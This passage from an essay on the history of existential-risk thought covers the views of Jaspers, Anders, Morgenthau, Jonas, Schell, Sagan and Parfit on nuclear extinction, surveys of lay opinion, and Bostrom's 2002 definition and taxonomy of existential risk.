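- Political systems change, and the one that people called totalitarian had already changed a great deal. A nuclear war would rule out any further change.
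- To threaten everyone with annihilation is itself totalitarian, because it turns the planet into a concentration camp with no way out.

The point about change is the strongest objection. People can outlive a tyranny, and their grandchildren may overthrow it, but nobody recovers from extinction. The Soviet Union, the regime Jaspers had in mind, dissolved in 1991 without a nuclear war, which supports Anders. Its collapse is weaker evidence about a worldwide tyranny, which would have no foreign rivals to put pressure on it.

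Neither man put the disagreement into numbers, but a simple model shows what it turns on. Let $p$ be the probability that resisting total rule ends in extinction, and assume that otherwise freedom survives. Let $q$ be the probability that a tyranny established by surrender never ends. Give a free future the value 1, extinction the value 0 and endless tyranny the value $t$, and ignore the harm done by a tyranny that eventually falls. Resistance then has the higher expected value if

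$$1 - p > 1 - q(1 - t), \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p < q(1 - t)$$

If the tyranny is certain to last for ever and is as bad as extinction, then $q = 1$ and $t = 0$, and resistance is worth any risk short of certain extinction. If the tyranny has an even chance of falling, the acceptable risk drops to 50 per cent. If endless tyranny also has half the value of a free future, the acceptable risk is 25 per cent. Anders's argument about change supports a lower $q$. Someone who thinks endless tyranny would be worse than extinction will give $t$ a negative value and accept more risk than someone who thinks the two are equally bad.

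Jaspers would probably have rejected the model. He wrote that man must grow in freedom or forfeit "his right to live", a claim about human dignity that cannot easily be weighed against anything. This claim also exposes him to an objection from Anders, which Bousquet reports. Dying for freedom is a sacrifice, but Anders called it murder to stake all life on freedom, because that commits millions of others without their consent.

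### Morgenthau: death without posterity

Hans Morgenthau was a German-born political scientist in Chicago, famous for arguing that states pursue power. During the 1950s he supported the hydrogen bomb and considered how the United States might fight a limited nuclear war. By the 1960s he was calling nuclear weapons instruments of suicide and genocide, and arguing for a world government. Jaspers seems to have influenced this change. Morgenthau reviewed Jaspers's *The Future of Mankind* in February 1961, praising it as the only systematic attempt to fit atomic power into a philosophy, and that September he published the essay "Death in the Nuclear Age".

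In Bousquet's account of the essay, Morgenthau begins by asking how people find meaning in their lives despite knowing that they will die. Some believe in a life after death, but he thinks modern secular societies have lost this belief. Others gain some power over death by choosing when and for what they will die, as a soldier or a martyr does. People can also hope that something of them will last, such as their reputation, their children or their part in a civilisation.

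Morgenthau argued that nuclear war would take away both of the options still open to people without religion. Some of his examples, excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *From Here to Eternity* (2018), come from the *Iliad*, in which Achilles avenges Patroclus and Priam mourns Hector. If a single explosion killed all four, nobody would be left to avenge or mourn anyone, and the two dead heroes would be part of a casualty count. Nor could anyone in such a war die as Socrates did, since he chose to drink the hemlock and people who burn in a city have no choice. Jaspers had based his case on the human capacity for sacrifice, and Morgenthau, who admired him, in effect argued that a nuclear war leaves no room for it.

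Morgenthau's argument may prove too much. Humanity will die out eventually, so one day nobody will remember Hector, whatever governments do about the bomb. If a death has meaning only when someone always remembers it, no death has ever had meaning. If being remembered for some centuries is enough, Hector's death already has its meaning and no later war can remove it. The argument works best for people living now, whose plans and sacrifices depend on others coming after them. It explains why dying in an extinction would be worse for them than an ordinary death, but it gives no weight to the lives of the people who would have followed.

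Like Anders, Morgenthau thought that human minds had not kept up with the bomb. He returned to the subject in 1964 in *The Four Paradoxes of Nuclear Strategy*, writing that the conditions of life had changed drastically but people still thought, and acted through their institutions, as if they lived in an earlier age. His diagnosis is more hopeful than Anders's because people have replaced outdated ideas and institutions before, whereas if the human capacity for feeling has a fixed limit, they may never be able to raise it.

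### Jonas: humanity as a forbidden stake

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984), Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who taught in New York, made the most systematic attempt to say what people should do about these dangers.

Jonas thought that earlier moral philosophy had taken humanity's existence for granted, because nobody had been able to end it. His main example was Immanuel Kant, who told people to act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. Jonas pointed out that a selfish generation can pass this test of consistency, because it can want happiness for itself without contradiction, even if that means there are no people later. So he proposed a new imperative, that people should act so that the effects of their actions are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life".

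The word "genuine" matters because Jonas distinguished the existence of humanity from its essence. Even if billions of people lived on, humanity could lose what makes human life worth preserving, which for Jonas was above all the capacity to take responsibility. Besides nuclear war and environmental damage, he discussed behaviour-controlling drugs, genetic engineering and life extension. His distinction comes closer than anything in Jaspers to the two halves of Bostrom's definition, since Jonas was concerned with technology in general and feared lasting damage.

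Jonas thought that people owe the duty to continue humanity to the idea of humanity itself, not to future individuals, who have no right to be brought into existence because they do not yet exist. He argued that humans are the only beings known to be capable of responsibility, so they are responsible for ensuring that such beings continue to exist. To show that a mere fact can create a duty, he gave the example of a newborn baby, whose helplessness obliges the people around it to care for it. But the baby already exists and will suffer without help, which is not true of people who are never born. The example may do little to persuade readers who do not already share his belief that the universe would be worse without responsible beings.

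Jonas's rule about risk is easier to separate from his metaphysics. He observed that everyone gambles, usually with other people's interests as well as their own. In his view, a political leader may even risk a nation's survival to save it from destruction, though not to make it richer or more glorious. But nobody may risk the existence or the essence of humanity. Jonas argued that humanity has no right to commit suicide, even if individuals do, and that no one can obtain future generations' consent to never existing. When the stakes are this high, he wanted decision-makers to give pessimistic forecasts priority over optimistic ones and to treat a possible disaster as if it were certain.

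Jonas's rule contradicts Jaspers, who allowed people to stake all life on freedom. In the case Jaspers described, keeping the bomb risks extinction and giving it up risks permanent tyranny, so either choice stakes something Jonas said nobody may stake. Treating both disasters as certain, or forbidding both, does not help anyone choose between them. A decision-maker needs to know which disaster is more likely and which is worse, but Jonas's rule discourages asking which is more likely.

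### Whether these were nuclear existentialists

Bousquet groups Camus, Sartre, Jaspers, Morgenthau and Anders as "nuclear existentialists". Existentialism is a loose philosophical movement that asks how people can live freely and honestly, knowing that they will die and that the world may have no purpose. He finds that these writers applied its questions about individual death to human extinction. They saw the bomb as a symptom of nihilism, the loss of all firm values, and hoped that fear of the bomb would wake people up. He does not include Jonas, who wrote later.

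He also criticises the group for treating the bomb as a trial that humanity must undergo to mature, which gives history a purpose they had no grounds to assume. He argues that they rely on changing individuals one at a time without explaining how this would change governments. He also thinks they put too much trust in fear, since people who are frightened and powerless may become fatalistic. As an alternative, he turns to the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, for whom morality starts from fear for another person's death rather than fear of one's own.

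The label fits Jaspers well. He expected the permanent danger to push humans towards their "highest potentialities", which is almost exactly the purpose in history that Bousquet objects to. It also fits Morgenthau's "Death in the Nuclear Age", though not all of his work on nuclear weapons. Greg Russell's *Science, Technology, and Death in the Nuclear Age* (1991) approaches the same subject through Morgenthau's realism, his theory that politics is a struggle for power.

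Anders is a poor fit for the existentialist label, and Bousquet acknowledges part of the problem. Anders did not consider himself an existentialist, and he accused the French existentialists of sharing the bomb's nihilism. In *Appetite for Destruction*, Rens van Munster and Casper Sylvest (2019) instead present him as a critic of technology who wanted to update Marxism.

The text of the *Theses* also counts against two of Bousquet's criticisms. Anders does not present the bomb as a step towards a higher freedom, and he closes by advising people who have despaired to carry on as though they had not. He calls the fear he recommends a loving fear, felt for everyone in the world and for the generations to come rather than only for oneself. This is close to what Bousquet thinks the group lacked and Levinas supplied. Anders also wanted citizens to act in public. When eighteen leading West German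 physicists opposed their government's nuclear plans in 1957, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer told them the matter was outside their competence. Anders replied that nobody has special competence to decide whether humanity should exist, and that in a democracy everyone has a duty to interfere.

Bousquet's doubts about fear are more convincing, partly because Anders himself had described how people fail to stay afraid. The belief that fear is useful most clearly unites these writers, and Jonas shared it. He argued that people find out what they value by imagining its loss, a method he called the heuristics of fear.

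### What they lacked, and whether Bostrom read them

By 1979 these philosophers had described both parts of Bostrom's later definition of existential risk, but most discussed only the bomb, and Jaspers added only totalitarianism. None asked what a nuclear war had in common with a plague or an asteroid impact that killed everyone. Jonas came closest to a general category, but he was writing rules for the use of human power, so natural disasters hardly concerned him. Because he prohibited every gamble with humanity, he also had no reason to compare these dangers.

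They also did not estimate probabilities. Jaspers insisted that self-annihilation was probable, not merely possible, and Anders agreed, but neither said how probable it was or how a different estimate should change a decision. Jonas left out such estimates on principle because he thought nobody could reliably predict the distant effects of technology. His worry was reasonable, but a government with a limited budget cannot treat every possible catastrophe as certain, and without probabilities it has no way to decide which one to work on first.

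There is no direct evidence that any of these writers influenced Bostrom. His 2002 paper cites none of them. The resemblance between his definition and Jonas's pairing of existence with essence could easily be a coincidence, since anyone who asks what might go wrong for humanity as a whole is likely to think of both its death and its degradation. Their ideas may have reached him indirectly, through later writers on nuclear war such as Jonathan Schell, but similar themes are not enough to show that they did.

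## Why extinction came to be counted as worse than the deaths it causes

Hans Jonas argued that people must not gamble with humanity's existence, but he never tried to measure how bad losing the gamble would be. Between 1982 and 1984 a journalist, an astronomer and a philosopher took up that question. All three thought that a nuclear war that killed everyone would be much worse than one that killed nearly everyone.

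### Schell's second death

Jonathan Schell argued in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that extinction by nuclear weapons would combine two losses, the early deaths of everyone alive and the loss of all the generations that would have followed them. He called the death of the species a "second death" and thought the cancelled generations were in a sense the larger loss. Anders had used similar words about the past, which he said would die a second time when nobody was left to remember it, whereas Schell was thinking mainly of people who would never live.

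In a nuclear war both losses would happen together, so he imagined two catastrophes that separate them. In one, a war kills billions, but a few million people survive on a habitable planet and their descendants may eventually restore the population. In the other, a substance sterilises everyone but does no other harm, and humanity gradually dies out. Nobody dies early in this second case, so if the sterilisation is terrible, it must be for some other reason.

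If humanity died out because everyone had been sterilised, living people would still be harmed. Many would have wanted children, and the last of them would grow old with nobody younger to look after them. The case shows that extinction can be bad without killing anyone, but it does not show that the unborn are harmed.

Schell saw this difficulty himself. He wrote that the living will not suffer the loss, because they will be dead, and that the unborn cannot regret missing their chance to exist. Extinction might look like humanity's greatest misfortune, yet "it doesn't seem to happen to anybody". Elsewhere in the book he described future generations as innocent people whom nobody has consulted, which makes them sound like victims. He never quite reconciled the two descriptions. Much of the time he located the loss in what the political theorist Hannah Arendt called the common world, meaning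 the institutions, cities, art and science that people build together. The common world outlasts each person who helps build it, but it would not survive extinction.

He also denied that anyone could measure humanity's worth. People judge tools by their usefulness, laws by their justice and paintings by their beauty. He argued that all these standards presuppose people to use the tools, obey the laws and look at the paintings, so they cannot be applied to humanity as a whole.

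This does not follow, because even if only humans can apply a standard, they can apply it to times when no humans exist. Someone alive today can judge that a thousand more years of good lives would be better than a thousand years of empty cities, just as a dying woman can judge that it would be better for her children to be happy after her death. Schell is more persuasive against people who, like Jaspers, would risk human extinction for an ideal. He replies that a person can die for others but humanity has no others to die for, and he compares risking the species for freedom to burning down a house to redecorate the living room.

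Schell's rule about risk resembles Jonas's. He wrote that the stake in extinction is infinite for human purposes and that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", so people should act as though they knew that a nuclear war would end the species. But if the loss is infinite, a 1 per cent chance of extinction is as bad in expectation as a 50 per cent chance, and a treaty that cut the risk from 50 per cent to 1 per cent would not reduce the expected loss. Comparing policies therefore requires treating the loss as finite or finding another way to rank the risks.

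Schell did not think preventing extinction justified everything. He warned that governments already excused repression in the name of national security, and might feel entitled to much worse once they claimed to be defending human survival.

### Sagan's 500 trillion people

Carl Sagan (1983) put a finite number on the loss from extinction in a *Foreign Affairs* article about the nuclear winter calculations he had helped to make. He was answering people who said that the difference between a war that killed several hundred million and one that killed everybody was only a factor of ten. He thought this comparison left out most of the loss because it counted only the people who died in the war.

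He estimated how many people would otherwise be born. If $P$ is the number of people alive at any time, $T$ the number of years humanity has left and $L$ the length of an average life, the number of people still to come is

$$N = \frac{P \times T}{L} = \frac{5\ \text{billion} \times 10\ \text{million}}{100} = 500\ \text{trillion}$$

Sagan estimated that extinction would prevent about 500 trillion future lives. He assumed a static population, lives of about 100 years, and a future of about ten million years, which he took to be typical of a successful species. He did not state the population, but his total implies about five billion, close to the actual figure in 1983. By this count, he wrote, the stakes of extinction are a million times greater than those of a war that kills "only" hundreds of millions.

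The result changes in proportion to each assumption. A future of one million years would contain 50 trillion people, and lives of 50 years would double the total. The assumption about time is the most doubtful, because a species that can build hydrogen bombs may not last as long as one that cannot. If humanity avoided nuclear war this year but faced a one in 10,000 chance of extinction every year after that, it would survive for about 10,000 years on average, and the expected number of future people would be 500 billion. That is a thousandth of Sagan's figure, though still a hundred times the population of his day.

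The estimate also doesn't account for how good those lives would be. Sagan offered it as what he would count if he had to express extinction in numbers. He mentioned other measures of the loss, including culture and science, the planet's evolutionary history, and the significance of ancestors who had contributed to their descendants' future.

### Parfit's three outcomes

Derek Parfit (1984) put the comparison in the form that later writers repeat. Near the end of *Reasons and Persons* he asked readers to consider:

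1. peace;
2. a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population;
3. a nuclear war that kills 100 per cent.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Everyone can agree that each outcome is worse than the one before it. Parfit believed that the difference between killing 99 per cent and killing everyone is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

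Derek Parfit thought a war that killed everyone would be worse than the deaths it caused mainly because it would also prevent the rest of human history. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If all of that possible history were a day, only a fraction of a second would have passed so far.

Parfit thought two very different groups of people could accept his conclusion. Classical utilitarians would regret the enormous reduction in the possible sum of happiness, as Sidgwick did. Others think the mere sum of happiness has little value and care instead about the arts, the sciences and progress towards a just world. They would regret extinction because the highest achievements of these kinds probably lie in the future. Parfit's example was non-religious ethics, his own subject. He thought many people had worked on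 it systematically only since about 1960, so it was the least advanced of the sciences and might have the furthest to go.

The case for ideal goods was useful to Parfit because he did not accept classical utilitarianism, which, like the total view, can favour enormous populations with lives barely worth living. He called this result the Repugnant Conclusion and spent much of the book trying to avoid it. But the case for ideal goods would weaken if science, art and justice one day reached their peak. Extinction after that would prevent no higher achievements, so people who cared only about the peak would have less reason to regret it.

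Neither group needs an extremely long future to reach Parfit's verdict. About 4.8 billion people were alive in 1984, so the war that kills 99 per cent would leave some 48 million. If every future life counts as much as a life lost in the war, and the survivors are sure to recover, the last 48 million deaths would outweigh the other 4.7 billion once the lost future contained about 4.7 billion people, which would take only a few generations.

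Recovery is a much more demanding assumption, and Parfit does not discuss it in this passage. Let $N$ be the number of people alive before the war and $F$ the number who would live later if peace continued. Let $r$ be the probability that the survivors of the 99 per cent war recover and have the same future, and assume that otherwise they have none. The expected losses are then

$$\text{from peace to 99 per cent:}\quad 0.99N + (1-r)F$$

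$$\text{from 99 to 100 per cent:}\quad 0.01N + rF$$

When $F$ is very large, the comparison depends almost entirely on $r$. With Sagan's 500 trillion future people and a 90 per cent chance of recovery, going from 99 to 100 per cent killed loses about nine times as many expected lives as going from peace to 99 per cent. With a 40 per cent chance of recovery, the difference between peace and the smaller war is greater, because that war already loses most of the expected future lives. Someone can therefore care about the distant future as much as Parfit did and still reject his ranking because they doubt that 48 million survivors could rebuild.

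His conclusion also requires the future to be good on balance, since a billion years of misery would reverse the argument. Above all, it assumes that the absence of future people or their achievements can make an outcome worse even if it is worse for no one. Philosophers have disputed this assumption the most.

### Leslie and the size of the future

Bostrom also drew on *The End of the World* (1996), the Canadian philosopher John Leslie's book on the science and ethics of human extinction. Schell, Sagan and Parfit had concentrated on nuclear war, but Leslie collected many kinds of threat, including diseases, asteroids, experiments in high-energy physics and intelligent machines. He also listed some philosophical doctrines among the dangers, because people who believe nobody has a duty to bring happy people into existence might do too little to keep humanity going. He put the chance of extinction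 within the next five centuries at about 30 per cent.

Leslie is best known for defending the doomsday argument, which he developed from an idea of the physicist Brandon Carter. According to the argument, a person's place in the order of human births is evidence about how many humans there will ever be. Suppose the total will be either 200 billion or Sagan's 500 trillion. Everyone alive today is among the first 200 billion. If a person is equally likely to occupy any place in the order, the probability of being among the first 200 billion is 100 per cent in the short history and one in 2,500 in the long one. Someone who initially gave the short history a 1 per cent chance should therefore raise it to about 96 per cent.

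This would strengthen the case for preventing extinction by making early extinction more likely, which was Leslie's reason for urging caution. But it would also weaken the case by reducing the expected number of future people whom extinction would prevent from existing, in this example from 495 trillion to about 19 trillion. Many philosophers reject the argument altogether. One common reply is that any particular person is more likely to exist in a history with more people, so existing at all favours the long history by exactly as much as being born early counts against it.

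### If nobody is made worse off

People who accept a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone, will assess Parfit's comparison differently. The smaller war kills 99 per cent of the population, and extinction adds the deaths of the remaining 1 per cent. Leaving aside how the survivors of the smaller war would fare, the first loss is 99 times the second. They do not count people who would have been born later, because if those people never exist, the outcome is not worse for them.

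The philosopher James Lenman defended a related position in "On Becoming Extinct" (2002). Humanity will die out eventually, and Lenman could not see why, from a timeless point of view, later would be better than sooner. He thought people alive now still have good reasons to want their children and grandchildren to live well and not to be among the last. But in his view these reasons depend on the position of the people who have them, and do not show that the universe goes better with more generations in it.

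Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reached a similar conclusion about wrongdoing in "What's Wrong with Human Extinction?" (2017). She used contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People who will never exist cannot object to a principle, but existing people could object to dying painfully or early, or to the despair of expecting the end. She did not think that the loss of civilisation or rational life gave any individual grounds to object. On her account, causing extinction can therefore be very wrong, but only because of what it does to the people who live through it.

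Parfit had already argued that morality cannot depend only on what is better or worse for particular people. A community that chooses a cheap but risky energy policy will change who meets whom, and so which children are born. If the policy causes a disaster centuries later, its victims would never have existed under a safer one. As long as their lives were worth living, the choice was not worse for them, yet it seems clearly objectionable. This is the non-identity problem. Parfit found its implications so unwelcome that he wanted to hide them, if possible, from officials deciding about nuclear energy, who might choose better if they falsely believed they could harm particular people in the distant future.

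The non-identity problem damages the simplest person-affecting view, but it does not establish that extinction is bad for the reason Parfit gave. In the energy case, people will exist whatever the community decides, and some of the possible people would have better lives than others. One can believe that whoever exists should live well without believing that anyone should exist. The first belief does not imply that preventing all future lives is bad, so Parfit needed a separate argument that adding good lives or achievements makes the world better. He admitted in 1984 that he had not found a complete theory of this kind.

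In a posthumous article, Parfit (2017) pointed out that narrow person-affecting principles imply humanity would do nothing wrong if everyone chose to have no children and so ended human history. He called these principles deeply mistaken, given what later generations might achieve in the next million or billion years. His argument will persuade readers who find the implication incredible. But Lenman and Finneron-Burns accepted something close to it, and restating how much future people could achieve gives them no new reason to change their minds.

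### What the living have at stake

Some philosophers think extinction would be a great loss for reasons that don't depend on the happiness of possible people. One such reason is its effect on people alive now. Schell held that even the threat of extinction damages what they do. A politician who promises a better world for the next generation is speaking of people who may never exist. Painters have always had to fear that later generations will neglect their work, but now they also have to fear that there will be no later generations.

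Schell suspected that the damage had already begun. He suggested that recent artists had turned to performances that exist only in the moment because they no longer trusted posterity, and that love too had become confined to the present. This is weak evidence, since art changes for many reasons and he could not show that the bomb was one of them. Some evidence points the other way, since the American fertility rate (births per woman) reached its post-war peak in 1957, three years after Castle Bravo.

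In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler avoided the historical claim by making extinction certain. He asked readers to imagine living out a normal life while knowing that the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after their death. He thought many activities would seem pointless. A cancer researcher might stop looking for a cure, because it could take decades to find and nobody would be left to benefit. He also considered a world in which everyone has become infertile, much like the one in Schell's thought experiment. Nobody in that world dies early, including children already born, but he still expected widespread apathy and despair. He concluded that people depend more than they realise on strangers not yet born.

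Scheffler was making a conjecture about psychology, and some people might carry on much as before. People would still have reasons to relieve pain, listen to music or comfort their friends. His argument also applies better to some kinds of extinction than to others. If a war killed everyone in an hour without warning, nobody would spend years knowing that humanity had no future. The war would still cut off projects that people had hoped others would continue, but it would cause little of the despair he described.

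Johann Frick argued in "On the Survival of Humanity" (2017) that extinction would be a loss because humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not just for what it produces. He thought the right response to something valuable is often to preserve it rather than to make as much of it as possible. People who value a language or a species of tiger want it to survive, but they need not want the greatest possible number of speakers or tigers. Similarly, people can have a strong reason to keep humanity going without having any reason to fill the world with happy people.

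This supports Parfit's ranking, because a war that kills 99 per cent of people may leave humanity in existence and a war that kills everyone does not. It gives much less support to Sagan's calculation, since a population of one billion might preserve humanity for ten million more years as well as a population of five billion would. It also doesn't settle how much the value of humanity matters compared with other things. Someone who values a language might spend public money to save it, but would be unlikely to let people die for it. If the survival of humanity matters far more than that, Frick's comparison with species and cultures cannot by itself explain why.

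The South African philosopher David Benatar denied in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that extinction would be a loss for those who never exist. He argued from an asymmetry between pain and pleasure. For someone who exists, pain is bad and pleasure is good. If the person never exists, he claimed, the absence of pain is good even though nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad, because nobody is deprived of it. He concluded that never existing has an advantage over existing and no real disadvantage, so being born is always a harm.

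On Benatar's view, Sagan's 500 trillion people would be 500 trillion victims. He thought that, other things being equal, humanity should die out sooner rather than later, by having fewer children. He did not want anyone to kill the living, and he worried about the hardship of the last generations, so he too would regard Parfit's wars as terrible. His argument is weakest in its asymmetry between pain and joy. Many readers will wonder why the absence of pain can be good when nobody exists to enjoy it, but the absence of joy cannot be bad when nobody exists to miss it. His argument also implies that a life happy except for a single pinprick would have been better never started, which few people can believe.

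### What most people think

Parfit guessed that most people would see the greater difference between peace and near-extinction. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested this on 1,251 British adults, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and set the death toll in the non-extinction case at 80 per cent, to make recovery more plausible. Participants ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

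They also gave some participants other versions of the question. One replaced people with zebras, and in another the catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to remember the long-term consequences and an explanation that humanity might recover from the smaller catastrophe. In the last version, humanity goes on to a very long future without war, crime or depression unless everyone dies. Losing 80 per cent of its people does not prevent this future. The researchers also put the original question and the version with the good future to a fourth group, 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

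These are the percentages who judged the difference between near-extinction and extinction to be the greater one, among those who had ranked the outcomes as expected:

| Version of the question | British adults | Americans | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47 | 29 | – | – |
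| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Very good future | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Parfit was right about most people, at least in these samples. When the smaller catastrophe kills 80 per cent of people, it causes four times as many deaths as going from there to extinction. In Parfit's own example it causes 99 times as many, so even more of the people who judge by the number of deaths would presumably have disagreed with him.

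Schubert and colleagues infer that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The answers to the zebra question fit this, since people presumably feel less for zebras. The British answers about sterilisation, a case close to Schell's, also fit, but the American answers did not differ significantly from those to the original question. Reminding people about the long term clearly changed the answers in both countries.

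The very good future had the largest effect, which is also the hardest to interpret. Participants in that version read that humanity would recover and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Those in the original version read nothing about recovery, and those given the reminder read only that it was possible. The jump from 23 to 77 per cent may therefore come partly from the quality of the future and partly from the certainty of reaching it. As the calculation about recovery shows, a person who cares about the long term but expects the survivors not to recover should choose the difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction as the greater one.

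The percentages also leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes differently, about a sixth of the British adults who saw the original question and about a third of the Oxford students. Some of these people may have thought it better for everyone to die than for a fifth of humanity to live on after such a disaster.

In a separate survey of 183 Americans, the same researchers found that 78 per cent considered extinction bad. On average, participants were close to neutral about whether adding a happy person makes the world better, so there was little sign of the total view. Their views on the badness of extinction were more closely related to how good they expected the future to be (a correlation of 0.51) than to their opinion about adding happy people (0.22). Participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit about the three outcomes.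 This is at most weak evidence that reflection favours his view, since Lenman, Finneron-Burns and Benatar had reflected on the subject at length and did not share his reasons.

More recent surveys suggest that people do recognise the loss of the future when researchers ask for their reasons. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that between 66 and 70 per cent of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within a century would be bad. Fewer than a tenth thought it would be good, and the rest said neither. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die.

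These reasons seem to have little influence on what people want governments to do. When Americans ranked eight social issues, reducing the risk of extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another American sample, half the participants put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent or more, but the median participant said it would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing it became society's highest priority.

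Coleman and colleagues then tried to make the scale of the loss more vivid by first asking some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became the highest priority. The question lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20 per cent to 9.5 per cent. But when participants had to divide limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as health care or education, their preferences hardly changed. A short course in expected value reasoning did not change their priorities either.

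## Bostrom's definition of 2002 and his revision of 2013

In April 2001, Bostrom gave a talk in Palo Alto, California, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, which was concerned with the promise and dangers of nanotechnology. While Schell, Sagan and Parfit had written about a weapon that already existed, Bostrom mainly discussed technologies that nobody had built yet, such as self-copying robots the size of bacteria and machines far more intelligent than people. He soon expanded the talk into a paper. In a short notice on the institute's website, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he asked for comments and wondered whether the paper might become one of the institute's white papers. A journal published the paper in 2002.

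Many of the people who discussed such technologies were transhumanists, who think that humans should use technology to overcome their biological limits, for example by ending ageing or greatly increasing their intelligence. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of research on existential risk (Beard and Torres, 2024), describes how a transhumanist community formed in the late 1980s and 1990s, helped by the internet. Its members saw both promise and danger in the same inventions. Gene editing, for example, might one day reverse ageing, but it could also help someone make an unnaturally dangerous pathogen.

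In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy had concluded in *Wired* that some of these technologies were too dangerous to develop, and proposed stopping them by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Bostrom discussed the subject with Joy but doubted that bans would work. If a technology promised large profits and needed no rare materials or big factories, somebody would probably develop it anyway, and a single breach of a ban on self-copying robots could be fatal. He preferred to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that defences would be ready before the weapons.

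Bostrom probably coined the term "existential risk", but most of the evidence comes from him. In the 2001 notice he wrote of "what I call 'existential risks'", and in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) he described the 2002 paper as the one that introduced the concept. LessWrong's *Existential risk* and Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of existential risk* also credit him, though they may be following his account. The adjective was not new. According to Timelines Wiki, the phrase "existential threat" had been spreading since the 1960s.

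The claim about the concept has better support. Beard and Torres date the field to the 2002 paper because it considered all the dangers together, whereas most earlier writers had studied particular ones, and because it included the loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. Neither idea was wholly new. Isaac Asimov had surveyed many possible catastrophes in a 1979 book, as had Leslie in 1996, and Jonas had feared for humanity's essence as well as its existence. But Bostrom seems to have been the first to combine the two ideas in one definition and name the result.

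### Scope, intensity and probability

Bostrom began with risks in general and described the size of a risk in three dimensions. Scope is the size of the group at risk, intensity is how badly each member of the group would fare, and probability is how likely the bad outcome is. Leaving probability aside, he arranged examples in a grid of six cells:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
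| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An existential risk is therefore one that is both global and terminal. Bostrom called an outcome terminal if it either annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly, so that they have far less chance of living the kind of life they want. The word is slightly misleading, because a terminal outcome need not kill anyone. His personal examples include severe brain damage and a lifetime in prison, and his local ones include permanent enslavement.

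The grid explains why his definition of existential risk has two halves. Extinction would be to humanity what death is to a person, and permanently losing its potential would be like a life sentence. This comparison makes it natural to put an unending tyranny in the same cell of the grid as a war that kills everyone, but it does not show that the two are equally bad.

A single event can also fall into different cells for different groups. Humanity could outlive the ten-year Nazi-style Reich, but the Reich would be terminal for the peoples it exterminated. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be terminal for the cities it destroyed, but Bostrom did not count it as an existential risk because he thought humanity would keep its potential.

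Bostrom separated the last cell from the other five because nobody gets a second attempt after a disaster that is global and terminal. People learned to cope with epidemics, floods and car accidents by trial and error, since these happen often and leave survivors who can do better next time. Governments also have a weak incentive to prevent a global, terminal disaster, because most of the benefit goes to people in other countries and to later generations. Bostrom complained that scholars had done more work on the life of the dung fly than on existential risks.

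### Why an impossible disaster can be a risk

Bostrom could count the first atomic test as an existential risk, although it could not have ignited the atmosphere, because he judged risks by what people know at the time. People have to decide before they know the outcome, and they can only use a probability based on the evidence they have.

Bostrom revised the definition in 2013 in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, where he again treated risk as dependent on the evidence a person has. If someone cannot tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for that person even if it is empty. Bostrom described the relevant probability as roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have given the available evidence, so a groundless fear does not create a risk.

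On this understanding, a risk can grow or vanish when nothing has changed except what people know. It also matters how far they can trust their own calculations. Drawing on work by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, Bostrom pointed out that an analysis may give a disaster a tiny probability and yet contain a hidden mistake. If $X$ is the disaster, $S$ the possibility that the analysis is sound and $F$ the possibility that it is flawed, then

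$$P(X) = P(X \mid S)\,P(S) + P(X \mid F)\,P(F)$$

Suppose a calculation puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and in those cases the true chance is one in a hundred. The overall probability is then about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. These numbers are invented, but they show why the risk may be higher than a careful safety calculation suggests.

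Subjective probability makes one of Bostrom's historical claims harder to defend. In 2002 he wrote that, apart from comets and asteroids, there had probably been no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century. But a well-informed person who saw a large part of every nearby town die in the Black Death might reasonably have given some probability to the death of everyone. If ignorance was enough to make the 1945 atomic test an existential risk, the plague should count as one too. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom accepted that one could argue this about pandemics and close encounters with comets, and perhaps even about religious prophecies of doom. He still thought the atomic bomb might be the first clear-cut scientific case.

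### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes. Their names were inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper" and by the title of a book on general relativity. Three of the four definitions depend on "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings that humans might one day become. These beings would live much longer and have much greater mental and physical abilities.

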